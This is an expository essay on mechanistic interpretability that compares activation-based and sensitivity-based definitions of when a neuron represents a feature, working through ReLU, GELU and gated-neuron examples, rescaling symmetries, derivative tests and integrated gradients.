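# When does a neuron represent a feature? Definitions by strength of activation and by sensitivity

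## Neurons, features and the two definitions

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It consists of layers of neurons, units that each output a single number for a given input. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody specifies what each neuron does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the inside of the network to find out how it arrives at its outputs. A basic method in the field is to pick a neuron and ask which property of the input it represents, such as dog snouts or the colour blue.

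A researcher who says that a neuron "represents" a property may mean that the neuron's output is large when the property is present, or that the property's presence substantially changes the output, upwards or downwards. A neuron that dog snouts switch on represents them in both senses, but one that dog snouts switch off represents them only in the second.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in several numbers, usually the outputs of the layer before. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the pre-activation:

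$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, its activation. The simplest common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is $\max(0, z)$. A neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier whose neurons all have this form. Under their reading of the weights, which has become standard, an earlier neuron that fires excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

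A hypothetical neuron in a network that reads handwritten digits has two inputs. The first is 1 when there is a closed loop in the upper half of the image and 0 when there isn't, and the second does the same for the lower half. The weights are 2 and −3, and the bias is −0.5. A written nine has only the upper loop, so the pre-activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the neuron outputs 1.5. An eight has both loops, which gives 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the ReLU turns that into zero. A six, with only the lower loop, gives −3.5 and a blank page gives −0.5, so the output is zero for both. The neuron is a crude nine detector. The bias works as a threshold, so a faint upper loop with an input of 0.2 gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the neuron outputs zero.

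Language models contain similar neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the same combination of weights, bias and activation function in the neurons of the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. The original transformer used the ReLU, which is the simple case. Later models such as Llama 3 use gated variants, whose outputs can drop below zero.

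### Features and feature coefficients

*Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Joris Plettscher's bachelor's thesis at the FernUniversität in Hagen, starts from a textbook definition of a feature as a measurable property of a phenomenon. A feature is relevant to a task if it has any power to predict the right output. In images of handwritten digits, the whiteness of a particular pixel is a feature, and so is a circle at a particular place, which depends on many pixels. A corner pixel that is black in every image is irrelevant because it doesn't help predict the output.

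A feature coefficient is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the strength of a feature in an input. For the pixel, it could be 1 for white, 0 for black and something in between for grey. The coefficients of all the relevant features together describe the image as a list of numbers. The two inputs of the nine detector are feature coefficients if we make the generous assumption that the earlier layers recognise loops without error.

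Plettscher adapts this scheme from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who trained very small networks on artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their data, each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers know every feature because they put it there. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on photographs or text, and it is not settled what the list should include. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers three working definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can interpret, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to representing. Elhage and colleagues prefer the last and admit that it is slightly circular. The circularity is more serious when the definition is used to say when a neuron represents a feature, because it takes the word "representing"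 for granted, a problem the plain textbook definition avoids.

Researchers also use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues call the property of the input a "concept" and use "feature" for the corresponding structure inside the network. Olah and colleagues often call the neuron itself a feature. Plettscher uses "feature" for a property of the input. The question of what a neuron represents only makes sense with this last usage, because if the neuron is the feature, there is no relation between them to define.

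### The activation definition and the sensitivity definition

Plettscher's thesis gives two possible definitions of when a neuron represents a feature. Under the activation definition, it does if its output has significant magnitude when the feature is present. Under the sensitivity definition, it does if the feature's presence significantly changes its activation. Plettscher gives the example of a shape in an image. If the shape makes the neuron's activation much higher, the neuron represents the shape under both definitions. If the shape makes the activation much lower, the neuron represents it only under the sensitivity definition.

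The nine detector represents upper loops under both definitions, but lower loops only under the sensitivity definition. It fires for the upper loop, and erasing that loop from a nine would take its activation from 1.5 to zero. A lower loop never makes it fire, but adding one to a nine reduces the activation by the same amount, so the neuron is equally sensitive to both loops.

Plettscher chooses the sensitivity definition because the thesis is meant to count every feature that significantly affects the neuron's response, in either direction, and formalizes it with the partial derivative. Plettscher writes that these basic concepts have no generally accepted definition and that the ones in the thesis serve only to explain its own experiments. The thesis is therefore not an authority on what "represents" should mean, but it is useful because it sets out side by side two ideas that most of the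 literature conflates.

A defender of the activation definition could try to recover the lost information by changing the features, so that the nine detector represents the *absence* of a lower loop. If the lower loop has the coefficient $l$, its absence has the coefficient $1 - l$, and on a written nine that coefficient is 1 and the neuron fires. But Plettscher's complete list of features can't include both the loop and its absence, because it excludes any feature that one can compute from another by multiplying by a constant and adding a constant. Under the activation definition, whether the neuron represents the listed feature then depends on which of the two is listed, and that choice seems arbitrary. Under the sensitivity definition the choice makes no difference, since swapping $l$ for $1 - l$ reverses the direction of the change but keeps its size. This is an advantage of the sensitivity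 definition, but only for people who don't care about the direction, which matters to anyone who wants to know what a neuron detects.

### Polysemantic neurons and the language of firing

The choice of definition matters most for the claim that a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it represents several unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron represents only one. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, not something that cats and cars have in common. Such neurons make it harder to read a network neuron by neuron, because a single connection between two neurons with five features each stands for twenty-five connections between features.

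Most descriptions of polysemantic neurons refer to what makes them fire strongly. AISafety.info's introductory explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons?*, describes a neuron with multiple features that can cause it to "activate strongly". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, refers to neurons that "often fire for several unrelated concepts". In Elhage and colleagues' account, the ideal neuron fires only when one specific feature, such as a left-facing curve, is present. Barez and colleagues' formal definition requires large activations for two distinct concepts, so a concept that silences the neuron can't satisfy it.

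In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that this bias extends beyond wording to the mainstream tools for explaining image classifiers. Feature visualisation searches for inputs that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, so these inputs contain as little as possible of anything that inhibits it. Attribution methods mark the parts of an image that contributed to a result, so they can't mark something absent from the image. Yet checking that the snout of a different breed is missing can help a network recognise an Irish setter. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron "encodes the absence" of a concept when adding the concept to a given input lowers the neuron's activation. The sensitivity definition counts this neuron as representing the concept itself, as an inhibitory feature, while the activation definition does not.

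Other phrases suit the sensitivity definition better. Plettscher calls a neuron polysemantic when it is "influenced by" several unrelated features, and a feature can influence a neuron by raising or lowering its activation. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) treats a neuron as a weighted sum of features and calls it polysemantic if two or more of the weights differ from zero. Like the sensitivity definition, this criterion ignores the sign of a weight, but it also ignores the size. Hardly any weight in an ordinary trained network is exactly zero, so without a threshold nearly every neuron would count as polysemantic.

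The phrase "responds to" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it fits the sensitivity definition, because a drop in activation is a response. But Olah and colleagues use it in the activation sense, for a neuron that fires at cats and cars. Plettscher's thesis moves between the two definitions. It first reports a definition from earlier work, in which a polysemantic neuron activates in response to several unrelated features, and then interprets this as a neuron on which several features have a significant impact.

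The difference between the definitions can affect measurements of monosemanticity. Plettscher discusses a score from Jermyn and colleagues, computed by presenting each feature alone at full strength and dividing the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its positive activations. The nine detector gives 1.5 for the upper loop and zero for the lower one, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But a researcher who counts the features that influence the neuron finds two. Whether that makes the neuron polysemantic still depends on whether upper and lower loops are "unrelated", a word that neither definition explains. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 raise the same problem, since curves in one orientation excite them and curves in the opposite orientation inhibit them, though few people would call them polysemantic for that reason.

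Superposition is a proposed explanation of polysemantic neurons. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. This works reasonably well when few features are present at once, because the overlapping patterns then rarely interfere with each other.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two features and two neurons to show that the two terms are not interchangeable. Each neuron starts out carrying one feature, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, although there are no more features than neurons and rotating back recovers both. This example depends on defining "responds" by sensitivity. After the rotation, one neuron computes about $0.71f_1 + 0.71f_2$ and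 the other $0.71f_1 - 0.71f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two features' coefficients. If these results pass through a ReLU, the neuron with the minus sign fires for $f_1$ alone, while $f_2$ only lowers its activation, so that neuron is still monosemantic by the activation definition.

### Three questions about one neuron

Asking what a neuron does can mean asking what makes it fire, what changes its firing, or what its firing changes later in the network. Keeping these three questions separate clears up much of the confusion. The activation definition concerns what makes the neuron fire, and the sensitivity definition concerns what changes its firing. Neither covers the neuron's effects later in the network.

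Olah and colleagues' case for the curve detectors includes evidence on all three. They collected the images that made a detector fire most strongly and found curves in the expected orientation. When they rotated those images, the detector gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. They also looked at which later neurons take input from the curve detectors, and found neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Any one of these findings could have held without the others.

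Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron combines two of the questions. The neuron must have large activations for both concepts, and interventions on those activations must affect the network's behaviour with respect to both. In their example, a neuron for "blue" has to fire at the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and shift the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher manipulates it. This is stricter than Plettscher's activation definition, but it still excludes concepts that lower the activation.

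The word "causal" adds to the confusion because it can describe experiments on a neuron's inputs or on its effects. Adding a lower loop to an image and seeing the nine detector's activation drop is a causal experiment on its inputs. Ablation, which means setting the activation to zero or to its average and observing the output, is a causal experiment on its effects. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. They put the claim that a network's activations carry information about a feature at the bottom, well below the claim that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway. If all the nine detector's outgoing weights were zero, upper loops would still activate it and lower loops would still suppress it, so it would represent the same thing as before on either definition, but the network would read digits just as well without it.

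## What each definition says about a ReLU neuron

One neuron with three input features is enough to show where the two definitions disagree. Call the feature coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, and let the neuron's output be

$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1.5b + 0.1c)$$

There is no bias. With each feature either fully present or absent, the neuron gives these values:

| Features present | Pre-activation | Activation |
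|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | −1.5 | 0 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both definitions need a threshold for "significant", and we use 0.8 here. Only a raises the activation above 0.8 when presented alone, so it is the only feature the neuron represents under the activation definition. Under the sensitivity definition, the neuron also represents b, because adding b to an input that contains a reduces the activation from 2 to 0.5. Feature c never changes the activation by more than 0.1, so the neuron doesn't represent it under either definition. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1.5 gives the same results.

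Feature b has no effect on an empty input, where the activation is zero with or without it. It can only lower an activation that another feature has raised. If c is absent, a fully present b lowers the activation by $2a$ or 1.5, whichever is smaller. The sensitivity definition therefore needs a rule about which other features are present during the test. Plettscher uses a lenient rule, which requires the tested feature to have an effect in at least one combination of features.

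### Two readings of "fires strongly"

Plettscher's thesis concludes that if a ReLU neuron's activation falls steeply as a feature gets stronger, the neuron does not represent that feature under the activation definition, because the feature makes the neuron less likely to fire. This is true of b in the example, but not in general. The activation of the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - b)$ falls by one unit per unit of b over the whole range, yet the neuron still outputs 4 when b is fully present. The activation definition requires an output of significant magnitude, and 4 is twice what the example neuron outputs for the feature that activates it most. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - b)$ represents b, even though b only lowers its activation.

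"Fires strongly" has two readings. On the absolute reading, the activation must be high when the feature is present. On the comparative reading, it must be clearly higher than it would be for the same input without the feature. The rule holds on the comparative reading, which Plettscher probably intended, since the shape in the thesis's example raises the activation.

The activation definition, if read comparatively, is the sensitivity definition restricted to increases, so the two differ only on inhibitory features. If it is read absolutely, neither definition includes the other. The example neuron represents b by sensitivity but not by activation, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - 0.01b)$ represents b by activation but not by sensitivity.

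An engineering trick provides a good reason to prefer the comparative reading. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, wanted to store networks with low-precision numbers, and large biases got in the way. They noticed that if a neuron's pre-activation stays above some constant for practically every input, one can subtract the constant from the neuron's bias and make up for it in the biases of the next layer. For the neuron above this works exactly, because with b between 0 and 1

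$$\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - b) = 4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - b)$$

Moving the 4 into the next layer doesn't change what the network computes. The new neuron outputs 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is fully present. On the absolute reading, the old neuron represents b and the new one doesn't, although both have the same function in the network. On the comparative reading, the answer is the same for both, because b lowers each neuron's activation by 1. A constant that an engineer can move to another layer without changing any result shouldn't decide what a neuron represents.

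Neurons of this kind are not unusual. According to Hesse and colleagues, a neuron that encodes the absence of a concept needs a negative weight on the concept and a source of positive drive. The drive can come from another feature, such as $a$ in the example neuron, or from the bias, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - b)$. The bias has the advantage of supplying drive even when the input contains almost nothing.

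### Firing that owes nothing to the feature

The absolute reading also counts features as represented when they have no effect on the neuron. Suppose the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 + 2a)$ and gives another feature, d, a weight of zero. The neuron outputs at least 5 whenever d is present, so on the absolute reading it represents d. The same reasoning applies to every other feature, which makes the list of represented features useless. Comparing the activation with and without d excludes d, because the difference is zero.

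The same error can arise without a large bias when two features usually occur together. Suppose that in the example neuron a stands for a dog's snout and d for a collar, again with a weight of zero. Suppose also that 90 percent of the images with a collar show a snout at full strength, that 5 percent of the images without a collar do, and that b and c are absent. The average activation is then 1.8 for images with collars and 0.1 for images without. The neuron therefore appears to detect collars, even under the comparative reading, if the comparison is between different images. To show that collars have no effect on the neuron, we would have to add or remove a collar and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

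The difference in average activation can even have the opposite sign from a feature's effect. If b occurs only in images that also contain a, and a occurs in 10 percent of the images without b, the average activation is 0.5 with b and 0.2 without it. The neuron fires more strongly on average when b is present, although b only ever weakens its firing.

Whether this matters depends on how the neuron is used. Someone sorting a collection of dog photographs could usually find collars with the snout neuron, though it might fail on a photograph where snouts and collars don't appear together, such as one of a pet shop. But a claim about what the neuron itself does requires comparing two versions of the same input. This is easy with artificial data but hard with photographs because, as Hesse and colleagues point out, removing an object from an image means filling the gap with something else, which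 may introduce new features.

### What the ReLU hides

Once the pre-activation is at or below zero, further inhibition doesn't change the output. In the example neuron, a faint b alone gives a pre-activation of −0.15 and a full b gives −1.5, but the activation is zero both times. A more negative weight can also make no difference. Features a and c together can't push the pre-activation above 2.1, so a fully present b brings the activation to zero whether its weight is −3 or −30. Hesse and colleagues observe that anyone who looks only at values after the ReLU can't distinguish a feature that inhibits a neuron from one that merely fails to excite it.

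This suggests judging neurons by their pre-activations instead. In the example neuron, each feature shifts the pre-activation by the feature's weight times its coefficient, whatever else is in the input. So feature b counts even when a is absent, and the sensitivity definition no longer needs a rule about context. The pre-activation is also clearly better for finding inhibitory features. Hesse and colleagues use it to generate images that drive a neuron as low as possible.

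The next layer never receives the pre-activation, so Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, question the use of knowing that an image produces a large negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero. In their view, negative weights matter when an image both excites and inhibits a neuron. A banana detector shouldn't fire at duck bills, for example, so something about ducks has to cancel the excitation that comes from the bill. They therefore looked for "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same neuron. For one of InceptionV1's curve detectors, they found images with an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another.

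The example neuron has its lowest pre-activation when b is present alone, but b makes no difference to the output there. When $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, the pre-activation is only −0.1, yet without b the neuron would output 1.4. If a and b never occurred together in real data, b would still shift the pre-activation but would almost never change the output, and it would be odd to say that the neuron represents b just because it has a weight for b. The activation is therefore the right quantity for what a neuron passes on, while the pre-activation helps explain how that value came about.

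Even so, an output near zero doesn't show that the information is gone. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress sixteen artificial features into four numbers and reconstruct them with ReLU outputs. They then trained the networks to keep the output for one feature, B, close to zero. In 100 such networks, they measured how well this output separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The suppressed output scored 0.505. When they restored only its bias to an earlier value, the score rose to 0.815. In every network, B still raised the pre-activation, but the lowered bias kept the total below zero.

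Judged by its activation, the suppressed output no longer represented B, but judged by its pre-activation, it still did. The activation is useful for describing how the network behaves now, and the pre-activation for showing how small a change would bring the old behaviour back. However, the result comes from tiny networks in which the layer that compresses the features was frozen during the suppression. When Samanta and colleagues let that layer learn as fast as the rest, restoring the bias no longer helped.

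They also tried using only the absolute value of the pre-activation. The score dropped to 0.159, far worse than guessing. These networks stored B and another feature, A, in opposite directions, so A pushed the pre-activation further below zero and gave it a larger absolute value than B did. A sensitivity measure that discards the sign can be used to find which features matter to a neuron, but not to tell which of them is present.

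### Neurons that can output negative numbers

Many language models use activation functions that let some negative values through. The GELU, introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below it, whereas the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. If the example neuron used a GELU, b alone would give an output of −0.10 instead of zero, so inhibition would leave a small trace. Such a trace can be enough to separate inputs. In 30 networks with GELU outputs, Samanta and colleagues' suppression shrank the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but its score for separating inputs fell only from 0.853 to 0.851.

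With a GELU, the direction of a feature's effect can also change with the pre-activation. The GELU's lowest output is about −0.17, at a pre-activation of roughly −0.75, and the output rises back towards zero as the pre-activation falls further. Feature b gives −0.17 at half strength and −0.10 at full strength, so increasing this "inhibitory" feature from half to full strength raises the output.

In the gated units of models such as Llama and OLMo, the sign of a neuron's output is partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron as computing two weighted sums, a gate value and a linear value. It passes the gate value through a smooth relative of the ReLU and multiplies the result by the linear value. When the gate is open, the output can be strongly negative as easily as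 strongly positive. Reversing the signs of the linear weights and the outgoing weights flips the sign of the neuron's output, for example from −5 to 5, but leaves its contribution to the network unchanged.

For gated neurons, it makes sense to read "fires strongly" as a large output of either sign, which Plettscher's phrase about significant magnitude allows. A feature that drives the neuron to −5 then counts under both definitions. But only the sensitivity definition covers a feature that closes the gate, since closing it takes a large output to nearly zero.

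There is evidence that the negative range matters a great deal in some neurons, though not necessarily in most. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, regard the habit of defining what a neuron represents by its high positive values as a leftover from the ReLU. They selected the neurons whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve and set only the negative pre-activations to zero, treating the gate value as the pre-activation in gated models. Doing this to 2 percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons harmed the models' performance far less.

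### Why a fixed threshold is arbitrary

So far the threshold has been 0.8, and nothing depended on the exact figure. But a ReLU neuron has no natural scale. Multiply the example neuron's incoming weights by 10 (and its bias, if it had one), and it becomes

$$n' = \mathrm{ReLU}(20a - 15b + c) = 10n$$

If we then divide the neuron's outgoing weights by 10, each later neuron receives ten times the activation through a tenth of the weight, so the network's output is unchanged for every input. However, the lists of represented features change. Feature c alone now gives an activation of 1, which is above 0.8, so the neuron represents a and c under the activation definition and all three features under the sensitivity definition. With a factor of one tenth instead of 10, the activation never exceeds 0.21, and the neuron represents no features under either definition.

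This rescaling works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $s$. *Path-SGD* (2015), a paper on training methods, calls two networks "rescaling equivalent" if one can be turned into the other in this way. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the leaky ReLU among the other activation functions that allow it. Using derivatives instead of activations doesn't avoid the problem, because the derivatives also grow tenfold.

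Training can leave neurons on very different scales. Nagel and colleagues found this in MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones. In some layers, the ranges of the weights differ so much between channels (groups of neurons that share the same weights) that storing all the weights with a common 8-bit scale cut the accuracy from 70.9 to 0.1 percent. They evened out the ranges with this same rescaling. Engineers thus change the scale of neurons for reasons unrelated to what the neurons represent.

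Arbitrary scales have also distorted pruning, the removal of the parts of a network that seem to matter least. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 without changing the function the network computed. A pruning method that keeps the neurons whose activations vary most then selected largely different neurons, with an overlap of 0.35, about what random selection would give. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, found the same weakness in rankings based on the derivatives of a network's error with respect to its weights. Two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but after pruning by such a ranking, one had an accuracy of 94.84 percent and the other 50.92 percent, close to chance. Kim studied attention heads, which are larger components than neurons, but the argument also applies to neurons.

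A GELU neuron doesn't have this problem, because multiplying its pre-activation by ten doesn't multiply its output by ten. Gated neurons still have part of it. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that scaling a gated neuron's linear weights can be offset by scaling its outgoing weights inversely, but scaling its gate weights can't.

Ratios allow features within one neuron to be compared regardless of scale. Relative to the largest effect in the example, a has an effect of 100 percent, b 75 percent and c 5 percent. Jermyn and colleagues' monosemanticity score is also a ratio. It is about 0.95 for this neuron, even though b can reduce the neuron's response by three quarters. Plettscher's thesis uses each feature's share of the neuron's total sensitivity. When the neuron is active, the shares are about 56, 42 and 3 percent for a, b and c.

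Ratios don't help compare neurons, because a neuron with a tiny effect on the network can have the same ratios as an important one. Asiaee instead multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared size of its outgoing weights. The two scale factors cancel, and in the rescaling test, selecting neurons by this score gave the same set every time. But the score includes the neuron's influence on later layers, which neither definition was meant to cover.

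The scale factor has to be positive, so rescaling a ReLU neuron never turns an excitatory feature into an inhibitory one. Feature b therefore inhibits the neuron at every scale, but the size of that inhibition, 1.5, depends on the scale chosen when writing down the network.

### The case for each definition

The best argument for the activation definition is that a ReLU neuron's output can show that an excitatory feature is present, but rarely that an inhibitory one is. The example neuron can't output more than 0.1 without a, so an output of 2 guarantees that a is at least 0.95. It also means that b is nearly absent. No output guarantees that b is present. The neuron outputs 0.5 when a and b are both fully present, but also when a is at quarter strength and b is absent. It outputs zero for b alone and for an empty input. If "represents" means that someone could tell from the neuron's output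 that the feature is present, the neuron represents a but not b, and the sensitivity definition is wrong about b.

The ReLU's threshold makes such detectors more reliable. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a layer is in superposition, each feature makes small unwanted contributions to neurons meant for other features. The ReLU removes these contributions as long as they stay below the threshold.

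Excitatory features are also easier for people to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues compared the images that most excite a neuron in InceptionV1 with those that most inhibit it. In the first layer, the inhibiting images look like the exciting ones with the colours reversed, and people could learn to predict one set from the other. In later layers, the pairings looked arbitrary and people couldn't learn to predict them. This weakens the case for listing inhibitory features, though perhaps not by much, since Hamblin and colleagues consider the most inhibiting images the least informative about what the inhibition is for.

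The argument for the sensitivity definition is that ignoring inhibition leads to wrong predictions. Someone who knows only that the example neuron detects a would expect an output of 2 when a and b are both present, but the output is 0.5. At $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1$ they would expect 1.4, but the output is 0. Black and colleagues' geometric picture supports the same conclusion. A ReLU neuron fed directly by the features divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary and is active only on one side. For the example neuron, the boundary is where $2a + 0.1c = 1.5b$. Feature b helps determine its position just as a does, and without b the neuron would be active whenever a or c was present.

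The inhibitory features included under the sensitivity definition matter most to someone who wants to know why a neuron failed to fire or how it will respond to an unfamiliar input. They are part of the answer, even if they are hard to picture. Including them makes the list longer and mixes what the neuron detects with what merely interferes with it. Keeping the signs in the list removes much of this problem. An entry of "+a, −b" includes everything required by the sensitivity definition and still shows that a is the feature to expect when the neuron fires.

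## The partial derivative as a test, and where it fails

To apply the sensitivity definition, a researcher needs a measure of how much a feature changes a neuron's activation. Plettscher uses the partial derivative, which is the rate at which the activation changes when one feature coefficient changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In Definition 9 of the thesis, a neuron represents feature $i$ if

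$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i}\,n(m(f))\right| > \theta$$

for some list of feature coefficients $f$. The function $m$ turns the feature coefficients into the neuron's input, $n$ turns that input into the activation, and $\theta$ is a positive threshold. Features usually reach a neuron through earlier layers, and $m$ includes all of them.

The absolute value makes this a version of the sensitivity definition, because a derivative of −1.5 counts as much as one of 1.5. The threshold is as arbitrary as any fixed threshold for a ReLU neuron, and Plettscher drops it when measuring, instead dividing the sum of a neuron's absolute derivatives by the largest of them. The result is 1 for a neuron with a single feature and 2 for a neuron with two equally strong ones. For the example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1.5b + 0.1c)$, it is 3.6 / 2 = 1.8 whenever the neuron is active.

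The word "some" makes the rule lenient, since one list of coefficients with a steep enough slope is sufficient, however rare that combination of features is. It also means that every feature with a large effect satisfies the definition. Suppose that in some context, raising a feature's coefficient from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present) changes the activation by more than $\theta$. The average slope between 0 and 1 is then greater than $\theta$ in size, so the slope at some point must be too. This argument only requires that the coefficient can take the values in between.

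*Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), a paper on learning models of a robot's environment, points out that a zero derivative at one point doesn't rule out an influence, while a derivative that is zero everywhere supports a much stronger conclusion. Most of the failures below come from checking too few points.

### What the test measures in a single ReLU neuron

If features feed a ReLU neuron directly, the partial derivative of the activation with respect to $f_i$ is the feature's weight $w_i$ when the pre-activation is positive, and zero when it is negative. So if the neuron is active for some input, it represents $f_i$ under Definition 9 exactly when $|w_i|$ is greater than $\theta$. The highest pre-activation that any input can produce is the sum of the bias and all the positive weights, so the neuron is active for some input if this sum is positive. For the example neuron the sum is 2.1, so with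 a threshold of 0.8 the neuron represents a and b, as before.

Under Definition 9, how often the neuron is active makes no difference. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.99)$ fires only when both features are almost fully present. If their coefficients vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that happens for one input in 20,000, and the activation is never above 0.01. But the derivative with respect to each coefficient is 1 on those inputs, so the neuron represents both features.

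This is hard to defend, because the sensitivity definition requires a significant change. A derivative is a rate, and a steep slope over a hundredth of the range produces very little total change. So Definition 9 tends to include too much.

### Where the derivative at one input misleads

When the neuron is off, all its derivatives are zero. If the example neuron receives b alone, its pre-activation is −1.5, and a slight increase in any feature leaves the activation at zero. Adding a at full strength would raise the activation to 0.5, but the pre-activation only reaches zero when a is at three quarters of full strength.

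The derivative doesn't exist at a pre-activation of exactly zero, because the ReLU is flat on one side of this point and sloped on the other. Inputs rarely land exactly there, but a neuron without a bias always has a pre-activation of zero when every feature is absent, and researchers often choose that input as their reference point. Software still has to return a number, and PyTorch, the library Plettscher used, returns zero. A researcher who computed the example neuron's derivatives with every feature absent would conclude that it isn't sensitive to any feature.

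Some features are either present or absent, so a slight change in them has no meaning. What matters is the finite difference, which is the activation with the feature minus the activation without it. The derivative can be far too large: $\mathrm{ReLU}(5a - 4.9)$ has a slope of 5 when a is present, though switching a on changes the activation by only 0.1. It can also be far too small. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

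$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4a - 1.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4a - 2.5)$$

Its output is 0 until $a$ reaches 0.375, then rises to 1 at 0.625 and stays there. The slope is zero at both $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, although switching the feature on raises the output from 0 to 1. The slope is 4 between 0.375 and 0.625, where no real input lies.

The flat stretch at the top is an example of saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a method based on it attributes none of the output to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input. A feature coefficient can't reach 2, but the same problem occurs between 0 and 1 with $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$, which is flat above $x = 0.5$.

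A single ReLU neuron's activation has no upper limit, so an excitatory feature that feeds it directly can't saturate it, but an inhibitory feature can. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2b)$, the activation has already fallen from 1 to zero when b is at half strength. At full strength, the derivative with respect to b is zero because b has already turned the neuron off, so b appears to have no effect.

### Integrated gradients

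Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. The method requires a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. A researcher draws a straight line from the baseline to the input of interest and computes a feature's partial derivative at evenly spaced points along it. The feature's score, or attribution, is the average of these derivatives multiplied by the distance the feature has travelled. With $m$ points, baseline $x'$ and input $x$, this is

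$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the increase in the output. Averaging over a finite number of points introduces a small error. With 50 points, and with the slope at the kink taken as zero, 24 points have a slope of 1, which gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 percent of the exact value.

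The match between the attribution and the rise in output follows from a property called completeness. The attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i IG_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. Adding up the slopes along the path gives the total change. ReLU networks satisfy the conditions because a few isolated kinks don't affect an average over the whole line.

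The method can handle inhibition. Suppose the baseline for the example neuron is the empty input, and the input of interest contains a and b at full strength. The neuron is active all along the line between these inputs, so a's slope is always 2 and b's is always −1.5. Their attributions are 2 and −1.5, which add up to the neuron's output of 0.5.

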